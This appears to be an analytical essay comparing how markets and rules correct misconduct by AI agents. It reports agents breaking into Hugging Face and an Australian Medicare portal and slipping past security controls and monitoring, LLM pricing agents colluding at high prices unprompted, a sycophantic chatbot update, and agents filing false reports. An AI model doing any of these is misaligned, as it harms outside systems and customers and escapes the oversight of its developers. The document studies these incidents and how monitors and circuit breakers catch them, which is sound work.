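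With three fraudulent sellers, buyers kept fraud below 5% of revenue, and even with nine it reached only 10–17%. But they did this partly by cutting their purchases from about ten per round to six. Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations while the fraudulent ones fell to 0.4–0.5, yet buyers didn't systematically avoid sellers with lower ratings. When Karten and colleagues told the buying agents to compare each car's price, description and seller's reputation, the fraudster's share of revenue fell by about 30% in the market with six fraudulent sellers.

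### Price wars and collusion

Even when agents compare prices carefully, the result may not be good for customers. In the other market in *Agent Bazaar*, five firms sold the same product for a simulated year. Each unit cost $1, each firm had overheads of $2 a day, and about 30 customers arrived daily. Each looked at a limited number of firms and bought from the cheapest.

If the firms share these customers equally, each sells six units a day and has to charge about $1.33 to cover its costs. If one firm then cuts its price to $1.25 and doubles its sales to 12, it makes a profit of $1 a day. The other four are left with 4.5 customers each and need to charge $1.44 to break even, but they have to cut their prices to compete.

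The outcome depended heavily on which model ran the firms. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, while every firm run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived. These percentages come from only 15 firms per model. The price wars didn't benefit customers for long, because the surviving Gemini and GPT firms ended up charging about 3.4 and 3.7 times the unit cost, compared with 1.9 times for Sonnet's firms.

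Karten and colleagues also told some firms never to sell below cost, even if their rivals did. This reduced bankruptcies when customers saw few prices. But when customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five had the instruction. The simulation may exaggerate how fragile such a market is, because it taxes 5% of each firm's cash every day, which makes it hard to save for a bad week.

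Training worked better than instructions. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on simulated markets and rewarded it for stable and profitable trading. Before training, none of the ordinary firms competing with it survived, and afterwards 68% did. Training a buyer for the used-car market made less difference, and its detection of fraudulent sellers rose from 88% to 92%. The trained model scored 0.79 on a combined measure of stability, honesty, welfare and profit, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and 0.38 for GPT-5.4. That comparison favours the trained model, because the researchers had trained it to do well on much the same measures. They also tested it only against fixed opponents, so nobody knows how it would handle rivals that kept adapting.

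The trained firms kept their prices near $2, twice the unit cost and well above what they needed to break even. A price that keeps competitors in business can also overcharge customers. Economists call prices *supracompetitive* if they are higher than ordinary competition would produce, and firms can reach such prices without communicating.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models setting prices for a few competing firms quickly reached prices and profits above competitive levels, without being told to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, the researchers trace part of the behaviour to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

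*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that simpler pricing programs that learned by trial and error had already reached prices above competitive levels in simulations. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents can also collude by dividing up a market, and *Institutional AI* later tested fines against this form of collusion.

Fear of a price war can keep prices high. In a simple example, two shops buy a product for $1, sell it for $2 and split 100 daily customers equally, so each earns $50 a day. If one shop cuts its price to $1.99, it gets all the customers and earns $99 a day until the other notices and both drop their prices to $1. If the rival takes a week to notice, the first shop earns an extra $343, and the price war must last about a week to cancel that gain. If the rival's agent notices within an hour, the gain is only about $2, and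 about an hour of price war cancels it. Rapid reactions, which supporters of agent markets count as an advantage, can therefore make it easier for sellers to keep prices high.

Karten and colleagues describe their price wars as the opposite problem to collusion. The two sets of experiments differ in their models, instructions and market rules, so it isn't clear which result a real market would produce. Customers would notice and mind high prices, but they would have no better seller to switch to if every seller's agent behaved the same way.

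### What investors punish

Markets sometimes punish misconduct severely. The best evidence comes from studies of share prices by the economist Jonathan Karpoff and his colleagues. When news of misconduct comes out, a company's market value usually falls. Researchers subtract from that fall the expected fines and lawsuits and, in cases of false accounting, the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price. They attribute the rest to lost reputation, which leads investors to expect the company to sell less or pay more for loans and supplies.

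In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) applied this method to 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misleading investors about their finances. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 in expected legal penalties and $2.71 because people no longer trusted it. This reputational loss was more than seven times the legal penalty.

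*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws also lost market value, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties, so investors expected almost no further loss. Lenders and shareholders have to rely on a company's accounts, so they demand better terms from a company that has lied in them. But people living near a polluted river usually do no business with the polluter, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

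This fits the distinction between harm to customers and harm to outsiders. It also shows that harm to outsiders affects share prices when the law makes the company pay, since the share price fell by roughly the size of the penalty. But these studies cover only misconduct that regulators discovered, and they measure investors' expectations, which may differ from what customers later did. They also concern publicly traded companies, while many AI developers and small deployers are not publicly traded.

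### When losing customers is a sufficient penalty

The deterrence condition for fines can also describe customers who leave. Let *g* be what a firm gains from misconduct per affected customer and *V* the future profit it expects from each. If *n* is the share of affected customers who notice and *m* the share of those who leave because of it, the firm loses money from the misconduct when

*n* × *m* × *V* > *g*.

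Suppose a shopping agent steers its users towards sellers that pay a hidden commission, which earns its supplier an extra $5 a year from each user. If a user is worth $60 in future profit, the steering loses the supplier money only if it drives away more than one user in 12 each year. If half of those who notice leave, more than one user in six has to notice. The participants in Project Deal give little reason to expect so many users to notice without outside help.

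Losing customers should therefore be enough to correct failures that users see often and that harm the users themselves, such as wrong orders, late bookings and exceeded spending limits. It works less well for one-time purchases, because *V* is then small. Independent tests could extend it to hidden losses by raising *n*. For example, a magazine might give 20 shopping agents the same list and publish what each one paid.

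Better information would do less to reduce flattery. People who like a flattering assistant are more likely to stay, so *m* is negative for them, and some might keep it even if they knew it flattered them. When the harm falls on outsiders, *m* is close to zero unless customers have scruples. Collusion also brings *m* close to zero, because customers who want to leave find the same prices everywhere. In these cases a firm needs some other reason to change, such as a fine or the threat of a lawsuit.

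A firm can also lose customers when its agent harms outsiders. A business might cancel its contract after the agent breaks into another company, because it fears for its own systems. Customers may also boycott a firm because they disapprove of what it did to other people. The pollution study suggests that such reactions are usually small. They could be larger for agents, because an agent that breaks into one network might well break into another, while customers can't infer much about the safety of a factory's products from its pollution.

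### Field data that would test this

Researchers could adapt Karpoff's method by measuring customers' spending instead of share prices. They would collect several hundred incidents involving agents and record who was harmed, how badly, and when the public found out. For each incident, they would compare customers' spending on that agent over the following months with their spending on similar agents from other firms. Incidents that harmed customers should lead to larger losses of business than incidents that did equal harm to outsiders. If the losses were similar, customers would be protecting other people more than the pollution study suggests.

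Choosing the comparison firms would be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, so neither can serve as the incident-free comparison for the other. The comparison would also have to account for news coverage, because a minor incident that makes headlines may hurt a firm more than a serious one that doesn't.

A shopping platform could test whether customers switch agents when they learn they have overpaid. It would compare every agent's purchases with other offers available at the time, then tell a random half of users how much more they had paid than necessary. If many of the informed users switched, bad agents had been keeping customers who didn't know they were overpaying. If few did, either the loss was too small to matter or switching was too much trouble. The platform could then see whether suppliers improved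 their agents for everyone or only for the users who had been told.

To test whether flattery keeps subscribers, a developer could give a random group of them a franker assistant for six months and compare their renewal rate with that of other subscribers. The trial would need to last months because people who enjoy praise in one conversation may tire of it over time. To test for collusion, economists would need each seller's prices and costs from before and after it adopted a pricing agent, and the name of the model it used. If profit margins rose most where rival sellers used the same model, a competition authority could reasonably start its investigations there.

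## Which corrects conduct faster?

*Virtual Agent Economies* says markets respond quickly to unwanted behaviour, but nobody has measured whether a market or a set of rules corrects the same misconduct faster. The closest substitute for such a comparison is a handful of incidents whose dates are public. For each incident, one can separate the time taken to detect the misconduct, decide on a response and carry it out, and ask what pushed the firm at each step.

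None of these incidents is a clean test. One involved a chatbot, not an agent. The others happened while developers were training or testing models. No customer had ordered those runs, so no buyer could respond by cancelling them.

### A flattering update, withdrawn in five days

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company responded. Staff monitored usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

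OpenAI used two of the quicker routes, new instructions and a replacement model, and left retraining for later. Users' reactions helped prompt the correction, so this case is the strongest evidence for market pressure in the group. But those reactions don't show that OpenAI lost sales. It didn't mention cancelled subscriptions in its account, and few monthly subscribers would have come up for renewal in three days. The company may have feared for its reputation, or simply disliked how the model behaved.

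Users' approval had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. In trials before the launch, a small group of users liked the new version, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response. If the testers had been able to block the release, there would have been no delay to measure. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts stop a launch even when user trials look good. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even five days exposed many people to the problem.

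### Break-ins that took weeks to find

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July 2026. Dubach, a blogger who summarised Hugging Face's account, writes that the company cut off their access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face published a notice three days later and told law enforcement, while it still didn't know who was responsible.

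The victim could protect itself, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. OpenAI learned of the problem on 19 July through a security alert about its own network. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff began stopping the test runs that day, traced the Hugging Face breach to them on 20 July and disclosed the link on 21 July.

One OpenAI team had already seen agents getting round their restrictions in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the tests could continue. In early July another team repaired the faults it had found and restarted the tests. Counted from the late May sighting, the delay was almost eight weeks. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more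 than a day before the breach, but the company wasn't monitoring these tests in that way.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena the following week, and the EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information that same week, so neither could have prompted the pause unless OpenAI expected them. OpenAI attributes its new safeguards partly to the breach and partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra, so the effect of outside pressure is hard to isolate.

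OpenAI's disclosure had a faster effect on a competitor. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three break-ins by its own models. It notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. However, the earliest incidents dated from April, and nothing had given Anthropic enough reason to look for them until a rival published. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

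One part of the damage ended much sooner. A Claude model had published a harmful package on PyPI, a public software registry, and the registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it.

The slowest correction concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicines broke into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face breach, and emailed the agency in charge on 10 September. That was 84 days after the break-in, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the last month to "validating and investigating the facts".

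Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows the case through nearly 100 pages of government messages. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tips, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Reputation can discipline a firm only when people hear what it did, and here the agency, as the victim, had its own reasons to delay the news. After the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force within five days, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported.

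OpenAI was watching more closely by 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot that it wasn't supposed to use. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system flagged this after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות* explains that the automatic stop failed and engineers had to halt the run by hand. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause a run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert was false. If this alert was that severe, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

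| Case | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | What prompted the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | Same day | 2 days | 5 days | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring |
| Hugging Face breach | 8 days | Same day | Began the same day | At least 8 days | An alert about OpenAI's own network |
| Anthropic's test breaches | 12–16 weeks | Same day | Same day | 12–16 weeks | OpenAI's disclosure |
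| Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days | 5 days | 89 days | OpenAI's review, then its email to the agency |
| September training run | 15 minutes | Review began 3 minutes later | About 2.5 hours | Under 3 hours | OpenAI's monitoring |

The Hugging Face row runs from 11 July to when OpenAI began stopping the tests. Anthropic gave only the month of its first incidents, so its figure is a range. The Medicare row ends when the portal went offline, because the government's documents don't show when OpenAI stopped its agents from doing the same elsewhere.

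Detection took up most of the delay in every case except the last. If OpenAI had warned the Australian government within a minute of discovering the Medicare breach, and the government had closed the portal a minute later, the delay would still have been 54 days. When harm is hidden, therefore, a price or a rule saves the most time if it makes someone look for the harm.

### Records that would allow a fair comparison

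The table includes only detected misconduct, so it probably makes correction look faster than it is. It also mixes harm that millions of users could see with harm that left traces only in logs. A fairer comparison would record the same facts about every incident: when the harm began, when the first alert came, when somebody understood it, when that person ordered a stop, and when the stop worked. It would also record what prompted each step, who suffered the harm, how many copies of the agent were running, and whether the conduct returned.

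Firms would have to record false alarms too. Otherwise, a firm that often stopped its agents for no reason would appear to have the best record. To measure correction by markets, researchers would need to know which customers left or demanded new terms after an incident, and why.

The public record doesn't come close to this. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' conduct, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the alert on 19 July. The OECD's public list of AI incidents has an entry on Anthropic, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), whose AI-written summary places the break-ins "between April and July 2026". The Medicare case has the most detailed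 dates because a senator requested the government's messages. A private company in the agency's position would have had no such duty to publish them.

### Did customers punish the developers?

According to news reports based on unnamed sources, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose between August and late September 2026. Even if the reports were right, sales might have grown faster without the break-ins. Cancelled contracts and new contract terms would be better evidence of their effect.

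Some large customers did restrict their use of AI models that September, but because they worried about their trade secrets. In June, Anthropic had given itself the right to keep usage logs from its Fable model for 30 days. NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears* reported that Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and that Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for its own cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data software, wanted an irrevocable promise that Anthropic would keep no data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reported that a large American utility cancelled a planned test of whether Fable could run its core power systems after Anthropic refused to make the same promise.

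These reports show that business customers can react to a developer's conduct within about three months and are willing to give up a product they want. But the customers were reacting to a risk to themselves. Neither report describes a customer who left because an agent had broken into someone else's systems, which is consistent with the study of polluters' share prices.

The customers' demands could make such harm harder to detect. Anthropic said it kept the logs to guard against "complex and novel attacks". If it stopped keeping them, the customers' secrets would be safer, but investigators would have less evidence when an agent did something wrong. Competition for these customers would then make detection, already the longest part of the delay, take even longer.

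Contracts might still change as more come up for renewal. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, concluded that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish a pattern in the industry, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The firm's clients may ask for a right to prompt notice or to leave after a breach. Those terms would often be confidential, so outsiders might see only the developer's later conduct.

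### Five seconds in Chicago

The strongest case for a rule comes from a market that was already almost entirely automated. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in just over half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC, the two responsible regulators, published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. a large fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow an index of 500 large companies. The program adjusted its pace to trading volume, regardless of price. As high-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, volume rose, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Then an automatic safeguard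 at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

The exchange had decided on the halt in advance, so nobody had to recognise the problem or meet about it. The sequence doesn't prove that the halt caused the recovery, since the price might have turned then anyway. But the regulators' account supports a connection, because the balance between sellers and buyers improved during the pause. The rule also needed willing buyers at 2:45:33, and without them the fall would have continued.

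The halt applied only to one kind of contract. It worked within seconds in the market the exchange had authority over, but had no direct effect on other markets. Many individual shares and funds kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

### Circuit breakers for agents

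A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically stops activity when a measurement crosses a preset level. Tomašev and colleagues want one for agent markets. Its designer would have to choose what to measure, what level triggers the stop, what to stop, for how long, and what must happen before activity resumes. A marketplace might suspend one agent, every agent that runs on the same model, or all trading.

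The futures exchange could use the price to decide when to pause trading because a sudden fall in the price was the danger. No single number reveals most harmful conduct by agents. A jump in payments, messages or failed logins might show a cascade of errors, but an agent that quietly reads private files could leave all three unchanged. Pausing also can't undo some kinds of harm. Buyers may return to a market after five seconds, but a pause can't reverse the theft of a password.

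A sensitive trigger also produces false alarms. Suppose a marketplace checks its agents once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and a harmless surge in trading trips the breaker in one check out of 1,000. The breaker then halts trading by mistake 1.44 times a day on average. If each minute of lost trading costs $400, a five-minute halt costs $2,000, so the mistakes cost $2,880 a day. If a real cascade happens once in 100 days and stopping it saves $1 million, the breaker saves $10,000 a day on average and is well worth having. If each halt lasted an hour, the mistakes would cost $34,560 a day and the marketplace would do better without the breaker.

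The example favours short halts that need nobody's approval. Over 100 days the marketplace would have about 144 false alarms and one real one, and a person who had to approve each halt might well dismiss the real one with the rest. OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June, although it was genuine. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule is meant to prevent this by making a stop the default, so staff need a reason to continue.

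People and agents also change their behaviour when they expect a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when an index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. Investors who feared they would be unable to sell had a reason to sell sooner. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. An agent might likewise rush its orders through as a measurement neared the trigger. A seller might also set off a halt to block a competitor, much as the marketing agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation filed false reports against their rivals.

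Whoever loses money during a halt therefore shouldn't have sole control over what triggers one. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale will prefer few halts, and so will a developer whose expensive computers sit idle during them. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's tests should continue on 27 June, although it later bore some of the consequences. A regulator could represent such outsiders, but it knows less than the operator about which alarms are false. One workable arrangement is for the operator to propose the trigger and the regulator to set a minimum, inspect the record of alarms and order occasional tests. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, which is a good reason for the tests.

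### Correcting a case and changing a practice

OpenAI withdrew one flattering model in five days, but this didn't end flattery across the industry. The models that Cheng and colleagues described in 2026 were still sycophantic, though some may have been older than the withdrawal. Lasting change requires all developers, even those that have never had a scandal, to test for sycophancy before every release.

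Firms can change their own practices in weeks. By 26 August, 37 days after tracing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI required close monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models used tools. The monitoring probably explains why OpenAI noticed the next escape, 25 days later, in minutes, but it didn't prevent it. The company then paused training for the second time in three months, as Babel's *OpenAI призупинила навчання нових ШІ-моделей через неконтрольовану поведінку агентів* noted. Its broader review was still finding old cases. Mediafax reported that OpenAI had by then notified dozens of other organisations about agents that had got round security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

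The monitoring requirement, the pauses and the halt in Chicago were all top-down rules, even though no government wrote them. An operator's rules can work this quickly because the operator already controls the system and needs no one else's consent. For the same reason, an operator can relax a rule as quickly as it adopted it, and its rules don't bind its competitors. Market pressure may well have made OpenAI keener to act, but inside the company the correction came by instruction. This agrees with Weitzman's observation that firms rarely use prices to run their own divisions.

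Governments need more time when they have to legislate first. The EU took more than two years from adopting its AI Act to enforcing the duties for general-purpose models. Australia formed a task force as soon as it announced the Medicare breach, but plans to introduce AI safety legislation only in 2027. A regulator that already has the power to act can move much sooner. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in any large company's shares when their price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule applied on every American exchange, which no single exchange could have arranged.

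A law can also charge developers for delay. If a developer had to pay a victim $50,000 for each day between discovering a break-in and reporting it, OpenAI's 30 days of checking would have cost it $1.5 million. It would probably have sent the email sooner, and perhaps taken more care to find the right address. But the charge would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery, and it might make a developer less willing to search its old records. Charging from the date of the break-in would remove that problem, since every day of earlier discovery would then save the developer $50,000. That charge would still work only if there were a real chance of somebody else finding the break-in first. The two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so a developer that never looked might never have had to pay them.
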